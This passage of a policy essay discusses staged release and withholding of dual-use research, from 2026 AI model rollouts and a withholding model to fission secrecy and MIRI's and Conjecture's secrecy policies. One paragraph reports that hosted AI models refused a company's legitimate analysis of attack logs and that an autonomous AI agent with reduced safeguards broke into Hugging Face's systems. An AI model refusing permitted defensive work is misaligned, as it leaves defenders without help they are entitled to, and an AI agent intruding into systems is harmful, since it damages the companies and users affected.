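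Leahy's decision matters for alignment research because a conversation was enough to stop one of the two student replications, even though Leahy had no obligation to listen. But OpenAI had mostly been unable to find out how far such efforts had got, and before the announcement it had not known whether other laboratories would soon publish something similar. The common recipient for private reports suggested in the previous section would have helped with both problems.

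A staged release can also end in a leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, where users sent requests to the company's computers, and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. The risk of leaks is one reason companies now prefer to give early users access to a hosted model without sharing the weights.

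### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 companies staged access by user rather than by model size. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing. By late May the project had about 50 partners, chosen because they build or maintain software that the internet and other essential services depend on. They included Cloudflare and Cisco, which run or equip large networks, and at least one bank. The partners used the model to search their own code, and Anthropic encouraged them to share the tools they built.

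Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. It also expected several other companies to have equally capable models soon. The restriction was therefore meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic planned to admit more partners in consultation with the US and allied governments, and to release models of this class generally once its safeguards were ready.

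Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019, when OpenAI was guessing what people might do with convincing text. Within a month, Mythos Preview had found hundreds of serious flaws for most partners, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

But choosing 50 organisations invites an antitrust objection. Some partners sell security products or network services, and their competitors outside the programme have to check their own products with a weaker model. Customers may then prefer the vendor with early access. Anthropic decides who gets this advantage, and it has commercial reasons to please large customers. The problem hardly arose with GPT-2, because the partners were universities working on non-commercial terms, though Solaiman and colleagues did warn about conflicts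 of interest if companies shared models privately.

US antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers but is much stricter about competitors acting together, so the objection would be more serious if several AI companies agreed on whom to leave out. The objection is a good argument for published entry criteria that a partner's rivals can also meet, and for an end date to the restrictions. It is a weaker argument for giving everyone the model at once, since a small software company gains little from equal access if attackers get the model on the same day.

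### The government withdraws a release

By June 2026 Anthropic had publicly released models named Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Washington then forced the company to suspend access to them. According to an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July.

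An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework, explicitly without a licensing requirement, under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. Yet OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and a Lawfare analysis concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government can therefore ask a company to wait without telling the public what it tested or found.

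The withdrawal was possible because Anthropic hosts its models. No order could have retrieved GPT-2's weights from the people who had downloaded them. Hosted access is the only kind of release in this history that has been undone, although users kept whatever they had made or learned with the models. People who were using the models for defence also lost access.

### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, and gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. The US government also got early access, which Google described as voluntary. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that capabilities at this level required "a phased approach".

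The experts belonged to a programme named Fairwind. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders who get priority. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reports that paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were to get access later, but that Google had not confirmed a date for a general launch at the time of the announcement.

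After a 13-day wait, Google released Argon to developers and businesses worldwide on 13 October (Reuters, *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*, 2026). It also expanded Fairwind to hundreds more partners. These partners get a version without the safeguards on cybersecurity requests, according to Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google designed the public version to refuse requests that could help with a cyberattack.

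Google therefore staged both when people got access and which version they got. The delay before general access was short, perhaps too short for a hospital to find and repair much, since even one serious Glasswing flaw took two weeks on average to patch. The difference between the two versions has no end date and may matter more, as long as attackers can't get around the public version's refusals. Admitting hundreds of organisations also weakens the antitrust objection, but gives attackers more accounts to steal.

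### Who does withholding delay?

Both companies assumed that restriction would hold up attackers more than defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a mathematical model of when that is true. A company already has an AI model that is useful for attack and defence, and it can choose among four policies:

- keep access controlled;
- give selected defenders a head start and release the weights later;
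- release the weights now, with safeguards built in;
- release the weights now, with hardly any safeguards.

Commey distinguishes three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute if they can't get access to the model. They might steal the weights, train a copy on its answers, or use a rival developer's release. Opportunistic adversaries mostly misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, often with little money.

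The main assumption is that sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a random time, at a constant rate of *λ* per year. The average wait is then 1/*λ* years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e<sup>−*λt*</sup>. Commey also assumes that the groups' searches are independent and that a substitute is either fully adequate or no use at all. Publication helps only those who would otherwise still be without one, so the capability it adds for a group at time *t* is

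*q* × e<sup>−*λt*</sup>

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group.

In Commey's baseline example, *λ* is 0.70 for defenders and 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, so they wait an average of about 17 and 13 months, respectively, for a substitute. After one year of withholding, a defender has a 50% chance of still having no substitute (e<sup>−0.70</sup>), and an adversary has a 39% chance (e<sup>−0.95</sup>). If the model is equally useful to both, immediate release would have added 0.50 units of capability to the defender and 0.39 to the adversary. Commey's baseline assumes the model is somewhat more useful for attack (*q* = 1.10) than for defense (*q* = 0.95), but the defender still gains more from immediate release, 0.47 units compared with 0.43.

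This illustrates the main result, that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. So withholding a model slows careful people more than careless ones when the careless have money, stolen copies or foreign models and the careful have to wait for permission. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes faster, at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2 for adversaries. Release then adds 0.82 to the adversaries' access, 3.7 times the 0.22 it adds to the defenders'.

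In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face first asked commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. It completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an openly available model that it ran itself. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The attacker's model had fewer restrictions than the defender's, but Commey rightly cautions that the case doesn't show that releasing weights would have prevented the attack.

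The result about access doesn't settle what to do, because opportunistic adversaries have almost no other route to the capability. Release gives them nearly its full value, and withholding delays them more than any other group. Commey's wider comparison also counts misuse, legitimate benefits and irreversible losses. In it, each of the four policies came out best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions: safeguarded weights in 44%, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and nearly unrestricted weights in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities. Widening the range of assumptions raised the share for controlled access to 32%, and narrowing it lowered the share to 8%.

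For a head start, the relevant number is the chance that a selected defender puts protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the general release. If defenders do so at a rate of *μ* per year and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>)

where *λ* is the adversaries' rate. Commey's baseline sets *μ* at 2.5, an average of about five months, and a one-year head start then succeeds 70% of the time. With the same rates, Argon's 13 days would succeed only 8% of the time. If defenders needed just two weeks, Anthropic's average for a patch, the figure would be 60%. The true rate for Argon is unknown, and the safeguards on its public version extend the head start beyond the 13 days. But the calculation shows why the length of an embargo means little without knowing how fast its recipients work.

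All of Commey's rates are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because a developer that releases comparable weights gives adversaries and defenders a substitute on the same day. Such releases are common. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. However, a small defender can't necessarily run a model it can download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3.

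The constant rate also conflicts with the decision rule in the first section. Under that rule, an author who expects rediscovery in 24 months has 8 months left after waiting 16. Under a constant rate with an average wait of 24 months, an author whose result is still secret after 16 months should expect another 24. Waiting then never strengthens the case for publishing unless the author learns that others have made progress. Research on a method probably falls between these two cases, because the rate rises as other groups build the tools and results they need. An author should therefore check for such progress on the planned publication date, rather than assume that the secret has lost value by then.

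### What an alignment researcher can stage

For a dual-use safety result, the sophisticated group consists of large AI companies with their own interpretability teams. Such a company might take six months to find the invented team's method, with its 15% saving, which is a rate of 2 per year. A mid-sized company with chips but no interpretability team, or a typical outside safety group, might take four years, a rate of 0.25 per year. After one year, publication would have raised the probability of having the method by 0.14 for the large company and by 0.78 for each of the others. On these made-up rates, the team can mostly ignore the largest companies, and the choice depends on whether the safety groups' use of the method is worth more than the mid-sized companies' saving.

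The team can then try to release the parts that help safety groups first. There are four obvious parts to hold back:

| Held back | What outsiders can have meanwhile | Who loses most time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the trained model and probes | Hosted access to test them | People who can't train their own |
| Code | A description of the method | People with few engineers |
| Hyperparameters | Results without the settings | People who can't afford many trial runs |
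| Large-scale experiments | Results on a small model | People unsure whether the method scales |

Withholding weights protects least when the method is public, as GPT-2 showed. It makes more sense when the finished model is the danger. Hosted access is a good substitute for releasing the weights here, because outside researchers could test whether the model makes fewer false statements, and the team could end access if something went wrong. Withholding code delays others less than it used to, because coding agents can now often rebuild a program from a clear description.

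Hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, are more useful to withhold. For the invented method, they include which layers to read and how much weight to give the reward. Finding good values takes repeated training runs, even with a coding agent. But outsiders need the same settings to check the result, so the team should give them to at least one independent group.

It may be best to stage disclosure by the scale of the experiment. A team could publish the method on a model with a billion parameters and withhold whether it also works on one a hundred times larger. Rivals would have reason to doubt that it does, because Chan observed that few earlier capability gains from interpretability had lasted at scale, and a test at full size is expensive. Meanwhile, safety researchers could look for faults in the small version. But some faults, such as a model learning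 to hide its uncertainty, may appear only in the large one, where nobody outside the team could look for them.

Staged release doesn't work for anything the paper already states. Once readers know that rewarding low internal uncertainty cuts false statements, the team cannot release that idea to safety groups first and companies later. The same is true of the size of the effect and the fact that the method works at all. The team therefore has to start by deciding what the paper will say. To withhold the 15% saving, it has to leave out the number and any table of training costs from which a reader could work it out.

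## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942: physicists who withheld results

When physicists withheld results on nuclear fission in 1940, their main rivals were in Germany. After the war, an American mission recovered 394 secret German reports, so historians can compare what the physicists withheld with what the Germans knew. The evidence on GPT-2 is weaker, because nobody can say what propagandists would have done with it in the months when OpenAI held it back.

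When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and new neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After a hundred rounds, 100 fissions become about 165 if *k* is 1.005, but fall to about 61 if *k* is 0.995. A small difference in how many neutrons the surrounding material absorbs can therefore determine whether a reactor works.

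### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wanted secrecy before anyone had discovered fission. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

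Szilard was in New York when he learned of fission in January 1939. When he pleaded for silence, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means "we may die of it". Fermi thought it was cautious to play down an unproven possibility, while Szilard thought it was cautious to prepare for it.

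On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was likely to do the same experiments. He made no definite request and mainly explained a cable that might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and had asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

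On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf proposed by telegram that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr agreed to take part, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. Joliot called the proposal very reasonable but too late, and then cabled that he would publish.

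Weart found several reasons for this. Joliot believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees without much standing. The group also thought that it might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first, and that private copies of unpublished papers would probably reach Germany anyway. Later in April, Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the principle of withholding results, but that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to study the question.

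False evidence of leaks also weakened the case for secrecy. An American news release had wrongly implied that a group in Washington had already announced the French result. At Columbia, George Pegram, the head of physics, had to decide whether to publish. He learned that a physicist in Illinois knew about the experiments, took this as a sign that the secret was out, and decided in favor of publication. In fact, Szilard had told that physicist himself, under a promise of secrecy.

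On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits this paper with setting off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The German part is less certain, because German officials held their first expert meeting on 24 April, after two Göttingen physicists had written to the government (Popp and de Klerk, 2023, *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*). Two days is very little time for a paper to prompt both the letter and the meeting, so the group's March paper may have been enough to start the German research.

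### The plutonium papers and the referee committee

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Germany, Britain and France stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. In February 1940 Szilard sent *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor to hold it. He also threatened, through Albert Einstein, to publish it unless government officials took an interest. At a meeting in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

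In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard an even more sensitive paper. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, which slow neutrons split easily. Separating it from the common uranium-238 is extremely hard because the two are chemically identical. Turner predicted that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element that could also sustain fission. This was plutonium, which chemists can separate from uranium. Turner agreed to delay publication.

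Then, on 15 June, *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described but had not connected their work with fission. The issue reached Berlin by July or August, according to Popp and de Klerk. A German theorist, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, had already worked out that a reactor would produce an explosive, but he expected it to be element 93. The Berkeley letter showed that element 93 decays into element 94, which was the element to look for.

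The Germans did nothing with this correction. Studying element 94 required a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and Germany had none running until autumn 1944 apart from a very small one in Bonn. German physicists also did not use the cyclotrons in occupied Paris and Copenhagen for this purpose. The most revealing paper to escape the censorship gave a rival the right idea but had no visible effect.

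It did help to settle the argument in America. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already organising a review of papers through the National Research Council. Weart dates his proposal to about the beginning of June, but *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history that the US government released in August 1945, puts it in April. Journal editors sent papers they were unsure about to Breit, who circulated them by post to a subcommittee of physicists and then told the editors whether to print. Sensitive papers went only to a limited number of researchers. The system was voluntary, and within weeks it covered all American work on fission. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially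 on a war basis".

Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Szilard had gone further and suggested paying young physicists who had not yet established reputations. The promise was kept. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes a list of 18 withheld letters and articles that the editor prepared for release in 1946. Two were reports on element 94 that Glenn Seaborg and colleagues had submitted in January and March 1941, which were printed in April 1946. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

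But nobody had set a date for the withholding to end. The editor published the plutonium reports eight months after the government had described plutonium to the public, and only after consulting two senior physicists, one of whom warned him about "spy scare hysteria".

### The graphite measurement

Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. A natural-uranium reactor therefore needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many. Heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, works well but was very scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was an ordinary industrial product, so it would be a practical moderator if carbon absorbed few enough neutrons.

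Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the size of the target that an atom presents to a neutron. They measured it by putting a neutron source inside a block of graphite and recording how far the neutrons spread. With *N* atoms per unit of volume, a typical spread *L* and a cross section σₛ for bouncing off a carbon atom, the absorption cross section is

σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

If neutrons spread twice as far, the graphite absorbs a quarter as strongly.

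In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's cross-section for absorbing neutrons at about 3 millibarns (3 × 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres), low enough to make a graphite reactor look practical. Szilard suggested keeping the number secret, and Fermi lost his temper. Then Pegram, who had decided in favour of publishing a year earlier, asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg did a similar experiment on the purest graphite that the German company Siemens made in quantity. They got 9.2 millibarns. They then burned some of the graphite, measured the ash and subtracted 1.7 for impurities, which left 7.5 for carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Since the margin of error was 1, Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable.

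He had been misled by boron in the graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that seven boron atoms among a million carbon atoms absorb more than all the carbon does. Much of it escapes as vapour when graphite burns, so it was missing from the ash. Fermi had the same problem that month. Szilard guessed that boron was the cause, but an expert at the American manufacturer dismissed the idea.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime figures with modern data:

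| Material | Wartime absorption (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Standard American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer graphite, from purer coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (1940), 4.9 (1942) | 3.2 | 0 |

Both sides had used a value for the scattering cross section (σₛ) that was about a fifth too low. Fermi's 1940 figure was nearly right only because other errors happened to cancel this one.

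### How much did the secret matter?

Germany rejected graphite in February 1942 and concentrated on heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Soviet, French and British physicists had also paid little attention to carbon, so publication could have redirected several programmes.

The German reports weaken this argument. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known theorist, had predicted 3 millibarns in 1939, so Fermi's number would have confirmed his prediction. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle reported boron in the Siemens graphite. In its review of February 1942, the army acknowledged the impurities but still rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make.

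Park and colleagues think this was a reasonable decision. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and could claim the highest wartime production priority. The manufacturer used hotter furnaces and washed its workers' clothes in boron-free soap. A test with the purer coke reached a *k* of 0.995 in May 1942, and the first reactor ran that December. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had ended in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of all kinds of coke.

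Popp and de Klerk disagree, arguing that the science did not force Germany to give up graphite and that doing so set Germany back two years. They cite a 1980 calculation that even Bothe's graphite would have worked in a larger reactor, and a 1947 exchange in which Siemens said it could have made purer material. Park and colleagues reply that the reactor would have been impractically large, and that Siemens may have meant hotter furnaces, which remove metals but not boron. Park and colleagues have the better case on materials, since the American supplier also told Szilard that boron-free graphite would take more research than it was willing to do.

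The two papers also differ on motives. Popp and de Klerk believe that German scientists deliberately avoided progress so that politicians would not demand a bomb. Their evidence is mostly a list of things the scientists failed to do, which low funding and low priority could also explain. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* reports that historians generally accept Mark Walker's explanation that officials and scientists thought a bomb could not be ready in time for the war.

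Germany spent about 10 million Reichsmarks on the whole project, or $2 million, roughly a thousandth of what the American bomb cost. Popp and de Klerk argue that Germany could have afforded a few plutonium bombs, at around $20 million for the first ones. They seem to have divided the $600 million cost of the American plants by the 36 bombs a year those plants could make. But a country has to pay for reactors and a chemical plant before it can make its first bomb, so the estimate is probably much too low.

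Publishing the number in 1940 would probably have led German physicists to look for boron some months sooner, but it would not have given them clean coke, a cyclotron or a larger budget. Withholding it was still sensible, because the Americans could not know any of this. It also did very little harm, since the people who most needed the result already had it.

### Silence as a signal

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. During the war, he noticed that foreign journals no longer carried articles on fission. According to *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, an encyclopedia entry, he concluded that other countries were secretly building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading scientists, to the official in charge of wartime science and to Stalin. The official later said these letters were one of the essential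 reasons for starting the Soviet programme.

Flyorov's inference was correct, but it may not have been decisive. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports, which began describing large British and American efforts in mid-1941. Those reports were much stronger evidence than missing articles. The silence was also not well hidden, since Time magazine reported the "voluntary censorship" and mentioned that *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

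Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that capable people took the bomb seriously, but not what they had learned about graphite or plutonium. A proof of possibility gives the same kind of hint. An alignment group that publishes regularly on one method and then stops would give a similar one, and an AI model can now check a whole field for such gaps with little effort. The group can make the gap less obvious by continuing to publish its harmless results on the same subject. Breit's committee also allowed harmless papers to be published, but most American physicists soon moved to war work and had little left to publish.

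### What made the silence possible

Withholding fission results required very few people to agree. In early 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the crucial neutron experiment, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. AI research resembles this only at the largest scale, where a handful of companies can afford the biggest training runs. Many more groups could find a cheaper way to fine-tune a model, and they can post the result online without asking an editor. Joliot's condition that a pact must cover every capable laboratory would therefore be much harder to meet in AI.

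Fear of Hitler persuaded physicists who disliked secrecy to withhold results, but most of them agreed only after the fall of France. AI developers have no such common enemy. They compete with one another, and company embargoes can protect a product as well as the public. Safety researchers share a worry about AI's dangers, but the dispute over RLHF showed that they disagree about whether delay helps.

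Protecting researchers' credit is the easiest condition to reproduce. A journal or an independent archive could record the date of a withheld paper and publish it later, and publishing a hash of the paper can prove priority even without a trusted editor. This would address the French group's objection about credit but not their worry about funding, which for an AI company comes from customers and investors.

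The physicists also differed from alignment researchers in their purpose. They withheld results to keep Germany from getting a bomb first, not to prevent one from being built at all, and their own side used those results to build it. The invented team would be following this example closely if it shared its 15% saving only with friendly AI companies.

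## Research groups that kept alignment work private by default

American physicists withheld their fission results because of a war, and an editor and a committee coordinated the effort. Two alignment groups have since chosen, in peacetime, to keep their own results private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did so in 2018. Conjecture, a for-profit company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in London in late 2021, followed in 2022. Leahy was the student who had decided in 2019 not to publish a copy of GPT-2.

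### How Conjecture's policy worked

Conjecture published its internal rules so that others could hold the company to them. It also hoped that organisations with similar rules could talk to one another more freely. The rules addressed only the harm of speeding up the arrival of AGI and didn't cover information that was merely embarrassing. Conjecture was sure that some of its staff would find ways to make AI more capable while doing alignment work, as the hypothetical team did with its 15% saving.

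Conjecture's policy listed examples of information to keep private, starting with code, techniques and theories that make networks train faster. Staff were also not to tell outsiders that Conjecture had used a published technique for faster training, or even that it was interested in one. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, because anyone can read the paper, but a competent group's interest shows which of thousands of papers to take seriously.

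Conjecture also kept secrets from its own employees, and justified this by calculating how the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. It falls to 21% if each person is 95% reliable and to 4% at 90%. For a project of five people, the corresponding chances are 95%, 77% and 59%.

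| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before it moves down a level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project, and the coordinator |
| Private | Whole groups, such as Conjecture and one other organisation | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | |

The coordinator, Leahy, had access to every secret. In the version of Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* on the company's website, the role passes down a list of senior posts. Leahy and the project's leader chose a project's level of secrecy at the start. Any new technical project that might conceivably advance capability was supposed to start as secret. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. When Conjecture published the policy, it was still looking for its trusted outsiders and was considering Christiano,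 among others.

The rules favoured secrecy at every step. The coordinator, in most cases with the project leader's agreement, could later make a project secret, but any single member could block its release. If five members would each approve a release with 90% probability, and they decided independently, all five would agree only 59% of the time. The true figure would be higher because colleagues influence one another. Project leaders were to check the access lists each quarter, but no secret had an expiry date.

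Conjecture classified whole projects because a few large secrets are easier to track than many small ones, and it accepted that this would hide more than necessary. If the hypothetical team had worked there, its reduction in false statements would have become secret along with its compute savings. The team's members could have agreed in writing to exempt the safety result, but that would only have changed it from secret to private.

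Conjecture told outsiders little about its private work. Staff did not volunteer that they had secrets, but if asked directly, they were to admit that a policy kept some things secret and explain why. At a conference, an employee could mention that secret projects existed and then describe only the public ones. Conjecture also advised that changing the subject is usually easier and safer than implying there is something to hide, which is in some tension with the rule about honesty.

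Anyone at Conjecture who leaked a secret on purpose, including executives, would be fired immediately. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate and explain his decision to the others who knew the secret. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would decide. Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes because it wanted to hear of them quickly. An employee who revealed a secret by accident was supposed to consult the project leader and the coordinator before speaking again to the people who had heard it. Conjecture meant the rules to prevent carelessness and did not expect them to stop a spy. For leaks by other organisations, the main penalty was a ruined reputation, which Conjecture thought was enough in so small a field.

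### MIRI's decision

MIRI announced its policy on Thanksgiving 2018. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Soares, then the executive director, as writing that most results would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Such a decision would usually require a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) links the policy to a research programme begun a year earlier. The programme aimed at what MIRI called deconfusion, which means understanding a subject well enough to think about it without constantly talking nonsense.

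Only some of the reasons Soares gave for keeping work private were about danger. Insights this basic might help people build more capable AI as well as safer AI. Researchers also found that they thought more freely when they could tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its risks only before wider release. And they could spend their time on new work instead of explaining half-formed thoughts to strangers. Conjecture's rules gave up the freer thinking, because its researchers had to consider secrecy before talking even to colleagues.

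Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences, but it has produced very little such data.

### What became of the two efforts

At the end of 2020, MIRI said the research programme had largely failed and that it was moving its main effort elsewhere. In 2024, it turned to policy and public outreach because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

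Conjecture did publish some of its work. In December 2022 its researchers released an early report on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into parts that are easier to interpret. The method became one of the most widely used in interpretability. In 2023 the company shifted to building AI systems whose reasoning people can follow.

Neither history shows whether secrecy worked. If MIRI had found something that would have brought AGI forward by a year and kept it secret, outsiders would have seen no paper and no acceleration, just as they would have if MIRI had found nothing. Secrecy may have contributed to the programme's failure by shutting out criticism, but the problem may simply have been too hard, and plenty of openly published research plans have failed too. The programme's failure as alignment research also doesn't prove that there was nothing to hide, since an idea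 that doesn't make AI safe could still make it cheaper.

Historians can judge the effects of keeping fission research secret because they have the German reports. MIRI could provide similar evidence by letting a reviewer read its old files and check which ideas other people have since published and how long they took. Even a few dozen cases would be a better basis for estimating how long rediscovery takes than the guesses alignment authors use now.

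### Leake's call to stop publishing

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake urged colleagues to stop publishing nearly all ideas and research about AI. Leake had coined the word *exfohazard*, which *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* defines as information that is harmless for an individual to know but dangerous once widely known.

Leake argued that a result that helps alignment is still harmful if it helps capability more, because what matters is which succeeds first. Far more people work on capability, with far more money. Making a powerful AI safe is also harder than making one, so a given piece of knowledge is more likely to complete the easier task. Research that makes AI more understandable or more helpful is useful to everyone who builds it, and most of them are not trying to make it safe.

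Leake argued that repeating an idea that is already public still brings it to more people's attention, and that a paper that makes only a small difference can still make things worse. Leake admitted that alignment would be harder if nobody published and that no good system for private sharing existed, but still advised researchers to keep their ideas to themselves. The exception was work on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it goals. Leake later explained that the main aim was to make people think about whether to publish, which they often decided without thinking.

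Habryka, who had argued with Christiano about RLHF, added that a technique that makes AI do what its developer wants in the short term also makes AI more profitable. Profits attract investment, and investors don't pay for the risk they impose on everyone else. He concluded that one paper could speed up AI by much more than its ideas alone would.

### The headcount reply

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied to Leake that he estimated more than ten times as many people were trying to build AGI or improve capability as were trying to improve safety. He calculated that, if the two groups were equally able, capability research would speed up by less than 10% even if every safety researcher switched to it full time. If safety researchers instead stopped publishing, and this made them half as productive, safety research would slow by 50%.

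Suppose there are 1,000 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers, and that at present rates AGI is 10 years away and a way to make it safe is 12 years away. Suppose also, generously to Leake, that the average safety researcher's published work adds as much to capability as one capability researcher does. If safety researchers stopped publishing, capability research would fall from the equivalent of 1,100 people to 1,000, and AGI would arrive in 11 years. But if silence also halved the speed of safety research, finding a way to make AGI safe would take 24 years, and the gap would grow from 2 years to 13.

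In general, silence multiplies the time to AGI by 1 + *e*/10. If it costs safety research a share *s* of its speed, it multiplies the time to safety by 1/(1 − *s*). Silence improves safety's chances in the race only if the first number is larger, which means

*e* > 10 × *s*/(1 − *s*)

| Safety progress lost through silence (*s*) | Capability contribution needed for silence to help (*e*) |
|---|---|
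| 5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 |

The 50% loss was Greenblatt's supposition, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Researchers who stop publishing can still talk to trusted colleagues, and the closed network that Soares proposed would preserve more of that exchange of ideas. Leake also believed that alignment work is largely sequential, so extra papers would speed it up less. If the loss to safety is only 5%, Leake's position holds only if the average safety researcher adds half as much to capability as a full-time capability researcher. That still seems high for most safety research, but it is no longer absurd.

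Greenblatt's comparison also treats ideas from the two groups as equally useful to capability, and an average can hide a few very large exceptions. *The problem with infohazards as a concept* argues that a few foundational ideas, such as Shannon's information theory, dominate scientific progress. On that view, 99 of the 100 safety researchers might contribute nothing to capability while the last one contributes a breakthrough. For *e* to average 10, safety research would have to produce a breakthrough every year that equals a year's work by all 1,000 capability researchers. Even if RLHF accounts for all of the 16 weeks at the top of Habryka's range for ChatGPT, the field would need more than three results of that size a year.

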